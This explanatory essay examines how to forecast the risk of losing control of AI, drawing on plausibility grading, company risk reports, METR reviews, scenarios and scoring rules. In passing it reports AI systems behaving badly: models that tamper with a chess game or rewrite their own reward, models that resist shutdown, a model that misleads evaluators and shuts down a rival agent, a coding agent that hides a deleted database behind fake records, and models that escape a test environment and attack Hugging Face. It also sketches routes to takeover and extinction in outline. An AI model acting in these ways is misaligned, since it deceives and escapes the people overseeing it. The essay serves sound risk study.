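Forecasters can use AI models in a way that allows more checking. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters known, has AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes. Harford describes a range from disasters that cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of humanity. The AI forecasters put the chance of an AI disaster of the largest size at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity to any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, more than twice the 3.85% that superforecasters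 gave in the 2022 tournament.

These figures do not conflict with the 10% in Kauk's study, because that question had no end date and included disempowerment without deaths. The advantage of the Outlook is that its forecasts of small disasters may be checkable while people are still interested in them. If its AI forecasters give 20% to each of 50 such events and about ten occur, that will be some reason to trust them on events of that size. It is doubtful that this trust should extend to loss of control, because a forecaster could be very good at predicting financial losses from AI and still be no good at predicting whether people would regain control of a system that was working against them.

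## Judging plausibility without a probability

Some researchers think nobody knows enough to estimate the probability of loss of control. They rate it in words instead, such as "plausible", "speculative" or "low risk". Words are easier to defend than a percentage, partly because they are vaguer. But authors use the same words to mean different things, and readers tend to turn them into probabilities the authors never gave.

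### Possible, plausible and probable

Scenario planners write several detailed stories about the future so that an organisation can test its plans against each. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. The futurist Joseph Voros gives a common set of definitions for the terms used in this field. A possible future might happen, even if it would take knowledge nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen given what people know now. A probable future is likely, usually because present trends lead to it.

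A scenario in which an AI system takes over the world using undiscovered physics is possible in this sense. One in which it copies itself onto rented servers and hides there has a better claim to being plausible, because people already understand the steps involved. Neither has to be probable. Many planners deliberately leave out probabilities, because managers who see them may prepare for the most likely scenario and forget the others.

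The risk analysts Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), whom Uuk and colleagues quote, instead treat plausibility as a measure of uncertainty that combines how likely something is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. If a weather model gives a 10% chance of rain, and the chance of losing control of AI is also put at 10%, the rain is more plausible because meteorologists have compared their forecasts with the weather on thousands of days.

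Glette-Iversen and colleagues accept that plausibility can also serve as a qualitative alternative where uncertainty is very high. Uuk and colleagues take this approach and drop likelihood altogether. They judge plausibility only by the quality of the evidence and whether it points towards or away from the risk. They argue that few experiments on AI provide information about probabilities, so any number would be hard to justify, whereas people can judge whether an experiment was well designed.

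### How Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence

Uuk and colleagues published their assessment in October 2026. They first read the main accounts of how AI might escape human control and extracted eight properties that such a system would need. Then they graded the evidence that AI has each one:

1. They chose 19 studies, giving priority to influential ones. Some studies bear on several properties, so there were 25 pairs of a study and a property to assess.
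2. Three of them separately scored each pair on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the experiment measures the property it is supposed to measure. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided.
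3. They gave each study a label. One "insufficient" score makes a study speculative. A study with no such score and at least two "reasonable" ones is highly plausible if it found the property and highly implausible if it did not. The rest are weakly plausible or weakly implausible.
4. They gave each property a label. "Highly plausible" takes at least one highly plausible study and no credible study pointing the other way. "Weakly plausible" means that the best evidence is weakly plausible and mostly points in that direction. A property is speculative if all its studies are, or if the evidence is evenly split.

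The table shows the results. Its last column gives the labels that Uuk and colleagues think a stricter and a more lenient scorer might have assigned.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for / against | Label | Strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative / weakly plausible |
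| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training rewards behaviour | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative / weakly plausible |
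| Situational awareness | Knowing facts about itself and its circumstances, and using them | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible / weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible / highly plausible |

Reward hacking is the easiest property to trace from individual scores to final label. In one of the two studies on it, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to beat a strong chess program, and some tampered with the game instead of playing it. Two scorers rated the study's construct validity "reasonable" and one rated it "insufficient", so the result was "reasonable". All three advised caution on content validity. Two advised caution on external validity and one rated it "insufficient", so the result was caution. With one result of "reasonable" and two of caution, the study counts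 as weakly plausible.

In the other study, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it. All three scorers advised caution on every kind of validity, so this study is also weakly plausible. The property is therefore weakly plausible, because both studies supporting it are weakly plausible and no study contradicts them.

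The label depends on very few judgements. If two of the 18 scores had been different, with two scorers rating the chess study's content validity reasonable, that study would have been graded highly plausible, the top grade, and so would reward hacking as a whole. However, Uuk and colleagues do not expect even a lenient scorer to go that far.

Much of the scorers' agreement could also have arisen by chance. All three gave the same score in 60% of cases, but 79% of individual ratings were "proceed with caution". Three people who each picked that answer at random 79% of the time would all pick it in about 49% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that runs up to 1, was 0.24. Uuk and colleagues point out that kappa comes out low when one answer is so common, and that a measure designed for such cases gives 0.67. They also note that one scorer chose "reasonable" and another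 "insufficient" on only two of the 75 items.

### Why "weakly plausible" is not a low probability

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control as a whole is weakly plausible. They use this label to describe how good the evidence is, and they say explicitly that it doesn't mean loss of control is unlikely.

A hypothesis can be unlikely even when the evidence for it is strong, and two invented cases show how evidence and probability can differ. In the first, someone gives a hypothesis a 30% chance, then sees a weak experiment whose result is only 1.2 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the chance rises to 34%, so the hypothesis is fairly likely despite the weak evidence. In the second, someone starts at 0.1% and sees an excellent experiment whose result is 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true. The chance rises to only 2%.

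Better research can't always raise a study's plausibility grade. None of the 19 studies had high external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think it may be impossible to achieve for the most dangerous properties. Nobody can responsibly release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it can evade recapture. Their grading rules reduce this problem, because a study can be rated highly plausible with only a cautious score for external validity if its other two scores are reasonable.

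The label also doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. Ten weakly plausible studies would get the same label as one. Strategic deception has six studies in favour, two of them speculative, and goal misgeneralisation has one, yet both are rated weakly plausible. "Speculative" can mean either that decent studies disagree, as two do on autonomous replication, or that all the studies are poor.

The step from eight labels to one verdict is the least secure. Uuk and colleagues do not combine the properties, because nobody has a tested model of how they interact, so their overall verdict of "weakly plausible" only summarises the state of the evidence. If AI needs all eight properties to escape control, then loss of control can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Situational awareness would then deserve attention, because the evidence leans against AI having it. If AI could manage without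 some of the properties, weak evidence for one of them would matter much less. The properties could also be more dangerous together than separately, for example if a system that knows when people are testing it becomes better at deceiving them.

Situational awareness also shows how quickly such grades go out of date. The assessment covers systems up to mid-2025. In the strongest study then available, models failed tests of whether they understood their own situation. A year later Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A forecaster who applied Uuk and colleagues' label to the models of late 2026 would be relying on evidence about older models, though the label may have been a fair judgement of the earlier studies.

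Uuk and colleagues' choice of influential studies probably made their verdict more alarming, if anything, because influential studies tend to have striking results and experiments that find nothing attract less attention. They acknowledge this and observe that even this selection produced no grade above "weakly plausible".

### Verbal ratings in company risk reports

AI companies also grade the risk from their models in words. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests meant to bring out dangerous tendencies, its model Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of the test environment. When several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. Anthropic added that the evidence could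 still plausibly support "very low".

A reader can't tell from the words alone whether the risk went from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 2%. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had supervised the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official scales also define the same phrase differently. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for chances of up to 10%, and American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%.

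Christiano's warnings are also hard to translate into probabilities. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Many people would take that to mean 30% or more. On the podcast in the same month, he called the risk of losing control within a year more like 10% than 1%. The two statements cover different events, since people could use obedient AI to stage a coup, but by "a reasonable chance" he may well have meant far less than 30%.

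Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its rating from a series of verbal claims. One is that severe misalignment which Anthropic doesn't know about, and which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour make it somewhat unlikely.
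- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Tests of the finished models make it unlikely.

Four modest claims can support a stronger one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and that one piece of "unlikely" evidence would lower this to 20% on its own, while one piece of "somewhat unlikely" evidence would lower it to 40%. The first divides the odds by 4 and the second by 1.5. Two pieces of each kind would therefore reduce the odds from 1 to 1 to 1 to 36 (4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 36), a probability of 2.7%. But if all four rely on the same assumption, such as that models behave the same way when nobody is testing them, they may count as only one piece of evidence, and the probability would be nearer 20%.

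Anthropic also claims that if such misalignment exists, its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If that means 60%, the risk by this route is at most 2.7% × 0.4, or about 1%, if the pieces of evidence are independent, and 20% × 0.4, or 8%, if they are not. Most people would not call 8% low. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the risk can depend heavily on whether the evidence is independent, which readers can't tell from a verbal rating. Kumari reports that Anthropic acknowledges models' awareness of testing as a weakness in its evidence, because models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect.

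The ratings also cover a short period. The August rating applies to the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, including one it used only internally. It has no stated end date, but in practice it expires when a more capable model arrives. The possible harm could come long after that. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that a model's actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". For example, a model could sabotage the training of its successor and be long out of use when the damage appears.

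Hubinger was one of that report's two internal reviewers. His forecast for the next decade is about later models, so it does not conflict with the report's rating.

### METR's reviews of the ratings

METR has reviewed several of these assessments from outside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

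Their reason matters more to a forecaster than their agreement. The methods that keep one model well aligned or well guarded might also keep the next one safe, but a risk that is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm becomes less reassuring as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities, and a year of rapid progress has since tested that reason.

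Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because a rating is informative only to the extent that the company would have given a different one if the risk were higher. Suppose the company would publish a "low" rating 90% of the time if the risk was low, and 60% of the time if it was high. An outsider who gave a 20% chance to the risk being high should lower that only to 14% after seeing a "low" rating.

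Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and they say its comments led only to minor changes and no new conclusions. After reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose and became less confident in the safeguards.

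In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger. METR published this review 16 weeks after the date the rating covered. With a delay that long, the company can already be using stronger models by the time an outside check on a "low" rating arrives.

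### Why a detailed story seems likely

People who distrust numbers often turn to stories about how AI might escape control. A story can show that an outcome is plausible by giving a cause for each event, but it can also make the outcome seem more probable than it is.

A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them, because each of them happens whenever the combination does. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) found that people often judge the combination to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. They asked one group of students for the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the chance of an earthquake in California that year causing such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for the first question and 3.1% for the second, although the second covered only floods caused by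 a California earthquake.

Professional forecasters did the same. At a conference in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. Their typical answer was 0.47%. The longer story was more convincing because the invasion explained the break, even though the story described fewer possible futures.

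Critics think that some of these experiments exaggerate the error. In the most famous one, most people judged a politically active woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) argued that many people understand "probable" as something like "plausible" or "fitting", and so had correctly answered a different question. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found, in a question about heart attacks, that the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

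This objection is a reason to be careful with AI scenarios. If readers estimate probability by judging how coherent a story is, a better writer will get higher estimates from them without offering more evidence. Asking readers first how many of 100 possible futures contain any AI takeover, and then how many contain the one in the story, should reduce the problem.

### What *AI 2027* is for

*AI 2027* is the best-known story of this kind. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its AI research. Chinese spies steal one of its models. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their latest system is misaligned, and a committee must decide whether to slow down with China close behind. In one ending the company carries on, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other it slows down, and people keep control.

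Such a story can be unlikely even if a reader finds every step reasonable. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Every further detail lowers that chance, including details that make the story more vivid.

Like any figure reached by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, the 11% covers only one route. Showing that the spies would probably fail makes the story less likely but has little effect on the probability of the general outcome, because fear of a rival American company could also persuade the committee to carry on. One can test whether a detail is essential by removing it and asking whether the ending still follows. The AI's misalignment is essential, since the takeover cannot happen in this form without it.

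The scenario's authors, led by Kokotajlo, say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would come next, without working toward a particular ending. After finishing the catastrophic ending, they added a more hopeful one that begins from roughly the same point. They compare the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan. In their view, writing out the whole picture exposes questions and connections that people otherwise miss, and concrete predictions let others see later who was right.

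They also said at the time of publication that the scenario was close to their most likely path, and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. The most likely path can still be improbable. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in each of the next two years and smaller chances in every later year. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is no earlier than 2030. Readers can easily overlook this when a title contains a year.

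Shell's planners wrote several stories so that nobody would fixate on one. *AI 2027* has a single main line that splits near the end, which makes it better at producing checkable predictions but worse at showing how varied the future could be. By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought the rapid acceleration was "happening in 2027 after all", in words quoted by Mother Jones. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

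Such evidence supports the early steps. If five of the ten steps have happened, the chance of completing the story rises from 11% to 0.8^5, or 33%. The evidence supports the later steps much less, because AI research can be fast without the resulting systems having the wrong goals or people failing to stop them.

### Asking whether AI could cause extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) uses scenarios to examine whether AI could succeed in killing everyone. It leaves aside whether AI would try, and gives no probability. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains this approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He doubted that forecasts such as a 0% to 10% chance of extinction by 2100 were much use for policy.

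They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat of extinction, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. One good counterexample would refute it. They looked for one in three areas:

- **Nuclear war.** They concluded that even all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
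- **Disease.** A pathogen that kills 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But they thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects. AI would then still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable, if AI could arrange their production without anyone stopping it.

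The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team as calling the last of these "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The same article reports that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but a study of what AI could do can't establish how likely that is. A task that is extremely hard for today's systems can be easy for later ones, and the chance that it happens also depends on whether any system attempts it.

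Vermeer's team found that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after human society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. Here "plausible" means that nothing known rules it out, which is a weaker claim than Glette-Iversen's or Uuk's definition requires.

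The requirement for an objective is disputable. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but AI might change the planet for some other purpose and cause human deaths as a side effect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophe does not require hostility, because a badly specified goal or competition between companies could produce it.

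RAND's conclusions are less reassuring about loss of control than about extinction. A system that controlled key infrastructure and could hide its actions might already be impossible to stop, even if it never tried to kill the last isolated communities. Losing control could also remove the obstacles to extinction that RAND's team identified. A commenter defending the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND argues that an AI system in charge of a population could order some people to kill the others, as governments have done in past genocides, and could take as long as it liked. RAND's team deliberately limited its study to techniques for killing everyone, so it did not set out to examine this situation.

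Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to estimate a probability. They divide the path to catastrophe into an initial failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it and failure to recover, and say that each transition needs its own evidence. They give a separate list for a slow handover of decisions to AI. Such lists prevent the common mistake of treating proof that AI can cause serious harm as proof that it can cause permanent harm, but they don't help anyone decide which path is more likely.

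### Outcomes nobody has imagined

RAND's team examined three threats that people already worry about. If it had found no way for AI to cause extinction, that would have been weak evidence that none exists, because three people in 2025 could not think of everything a more capable system might try.

Forecasters tend to underestimate what is missing from a list. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with a branch for all other problems. People assigned about 8% of failures to that branch. Another group saw the diagram with three of the main branches removed. Moving those causes to "all other problems" should have raised its share to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. Someone who lists the routes to losing control of AI and then adds a little for the rest could make the same mistake.

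*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can't give a probability to an event in the last group because they don't know what the event is. The paper also warns of the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones. It is named after the Roman poet, who remarked that people think the largest thing they have seen is the largest there is.

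They propose that some teams write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The two groups repeat the process, and in each round they identify some events that they had not imagined before. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, and specified the amount of radioactive caesium, the weight of explosive and the wind.

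The underlying model comes from insurance. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the size of one loss. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the expected number of events per year times the average loss. Suppose familiar kinds of AI accidents happen twice a year and cost $500 million each, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An imagined catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1% and a cost of $5 trillion adds $5 billion. An analyst who uses only past events would miss five sixths of this total, and any catastrophe no one has imagined would raise the expected loss further.

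Carpenter and colleagues want detailed scenarios that spell out causes and possible countermeasures, but Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that detailed scenarios mislead. These positions are easier to reconcile if the writers supply whatever detail an underwriter needs to calculate a loss and someone else judges how likely the scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this separation to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an underwriter can give an elaborate but far-fetched scenario a very low probability. They do not claim that it removes the deeper uncertainty.

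Underwriters probably could not do this well for loss of control. For the bomb in Atlanta, they can look up the value of the buildings and calculate how the caesium would spread. They have no comparable model of an AI system that resists shutdown, so their probability would be another expert judgement. The expected cost of extinction is also meaningless to an insurer, since nobody would be left to make a claim. The method is better suited to disasters with limited losses, such as an AI agent disabling a payment system for a week.

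Repeated scenario writing could at least give a rough idea of how much people have failed to imagine. Suppose two teams independently write 20 scenarios each and ten appear on both lists. Of the 40 entries, 20 appear on only one list. A rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for estimating how many species a collector has yet to find implies that about half of a third team's scenarios would be new. The rule doesn't measure how dangerous the scenarios are, and its estimate would be too low if the teams' lists overlapped because they had all read *AI 2027*.

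## Checking and revising a forecast before its date

Forecasters normally find out how good they are by comparing many forecasts with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and the average score over many forecasts measures accuracy.

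The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For someone who believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals q. A person who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 if they report 10%, 0.098 if they report 1% and 0.13 if they report 30%. Simpler rules can reward dishonesty. If the score were the unsquared gap between p and the outcome, the same person would do best by reporting 0%.

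### Why scoring fails for loss of control

A forecast of the chance of losing control within ten years is scored once, ten years from now. If people keep control, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 0.1% scores almost zero. The lower forecast gets the better score, but it would do so nine times out of ten even if the true chance were 10%. More events of the same kind would help only slowly. If each had a true chance of 1%, it would take about 2,000 of them before the average advantage of a 1% forecast over a 0.1% forecast was twice its standard error.

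A forecast of human extinction can't be scored if extinction happens, because nobody would be left to score it. If extinction doesn't happen, a forecast of p receives a penalty of p², so forecasters always do best by reporting 0%, whatever they believe, and the scoring rule is no longer proper. People could survive a loss of control and score the forecasts afterwards, but only if they knew it had happened. If an AI system hid its actions, they might wrongly conclude that the sceptics had been right.

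### What survivors can observe

Survivors never find their own extinction in the historical record, however dangerous the past was. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence depends on somebody being there to collect it.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of extinction over a century and another 1,000 have no risk at all. About 1,500 inhabited planets remain at the end, and none of them has had an extinction. People on a surviving dangerous planet who estimated the risk by counting past extinctions would get zero, when the true figure was 50%.

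Survival is still some evidence of safety. A third of the surviving planets are dangerous, so people who were initially 50% sure that theirs was dangerous should lower that to 33%. Some people object that survival is no evidence, since they could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie answered with the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

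This selection effect is weaker for loss of control, which need not kill everyone. If 30% of dangerous planets lost control and half of those died out, 15 of every 85 surviving planets would have a loss of control in their records. Their inhabitants would estimate the risk at about 18% instead of 30%. Selection hardly affects the record of smaller incidents, which is one reason to study them.

### Testing forecasters on nearer questions

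Researchers can at least check whether the people who forecast extinction are good at forecasting anything else about AI. In September 2025 the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

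| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

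Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains them all. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore probably closer to that of a single question than to the roughly 65 to 1 that four independent questions would give.

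Experts in other fields also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts less accurate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

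The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don support giving extra weight, on the basis of forecasting record, to either the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk or the more worried experts' higher ones. But 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, are a weak test of judgement about AI.

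After the mathematics benchmark results, a superforecaster who put the risk low mainly because advanced AI seemed far away should expect it sooner and, unless something else has changed, raise their estimate of the near-term risk. The results give little reason to revise a low estimate that rested on the belief that even very capable AI would be easy to control.

A later result supports the same conclusion. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The leading models had previously solved one each, and three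 between them. The median forecast was too low, but on a benchmark this small, solving a few more problems can raise the score substantially.

### Questions that a panel settles

Some questions about AI cannot be settled by any obvious measurement. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. LEAP instead settles such questions by what its own panellists say at a future date. This produces a definite answer, and a group's opinion is less erratic than one person's. It also changes the question, because respondents have to forecast what others will believe.

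The answers are easy to misreport. LEAP's organisers had to correct their first report because it presented a predicted 23% vote share for the rapid scenario as a probability. Vote share and probability of winning are different, since a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may be 90% likely to win.

Nobody can recover the missing probability from the predicted share alone. Suppose a respondent expects 50% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it otherwise. A predicted share of 23% then implies a 10% chance of rapid progress, since 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 20% = 23%. If the respondent instead expects shares of 70% and 0%, the same prediction implies a 33% chance.

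The organisers could ask a separate question about the chance that a majority chooses the scenario, as they did for AGI. But a panel would be a poor judge of loss of control itself, because its members might argue for years about whether a gradual handover counted, and they could be deceived along with everyone else.

### How far evidence should move a forecast

Even without a score, a forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to revise the forecast properly. Take someone who gives a 10% chance to losing control of AI within ten years. Over the next year, an AI agent might break into an outside company's systems without anyone having asked it to. The forecaster gives this a 90% chance if people are going to lose control and a 60% chance if they are not. There are two possible revisions:

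- After a break-in: 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 = 14.3%
- After a year without one: 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.37 = 2.7%

The overall chance of a break-in is 63%. Weighting the two revised forecasts by their chances gives 0.63 × 14.3% + 0.37 × 2.7% = 10%, the forecaster's original figure. This holds for any choice of likelihoods. A forecaster may know that the next revision will probably be upward, as it is here, but the less likely downward revision must then be large enough to balance it.

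A forecaster should not be able to predict which way their forecast will move on average. Anyone who is sure that next year's news will raise it from 10% to 20% already has a reason to say 20%. A record of many revisions can reveal this mistake. If someone's figure rises after every incident and never falls in the quiet months between, they are probably not counting the quiet months as evidence. A single rise, such as Christiano's between September and November 2026, does not show this mistake.

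### Warning signs chosen in advance

After an event, people easily convince themselves that they had expected it all along, so it helps to write down beforehand what would count as a warning. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, propose doing this with a method that American intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and military build-ups.

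They distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that could signal movement towards loss of control, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Their seven indicators are scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing aligned), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use. They then grade the overall situation:

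| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs at scale |

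All seven indicators had appeared somewhere by February 2026, so a forecaster learns little from one more example of any of them. Some would also appear about as often whether or not people were going to lose control. For instance, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code written by AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation. A forecaster has more reason to revise a forecast when incidents become more frequent or several indicators appear together, which the higher levels track.

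The levels are open to interpretation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025, then created over 4,000 fake user records that hid the damage. They see deception, self-preservation and scheming in its behaviour, so this one case combines three indicators with concealment and harm. The world reached Level 4 in 2025 if any one item in that level's description is enough, but did not come close if all of them are required.

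They took no position on the current level in February. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. Those incidents do not fit the scale neatly, because they began as controlled tests but ended in real companies' systems.

The scale may also give its strongest warnings too late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. They also do not attach probabilities to the levels, so a forecaster using the scale still has to judge how likely each level would be if the world were heading for loss of control, and how likely if it were not.

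### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the incident the first real case of loss of control, though its immediate consequences were limited.

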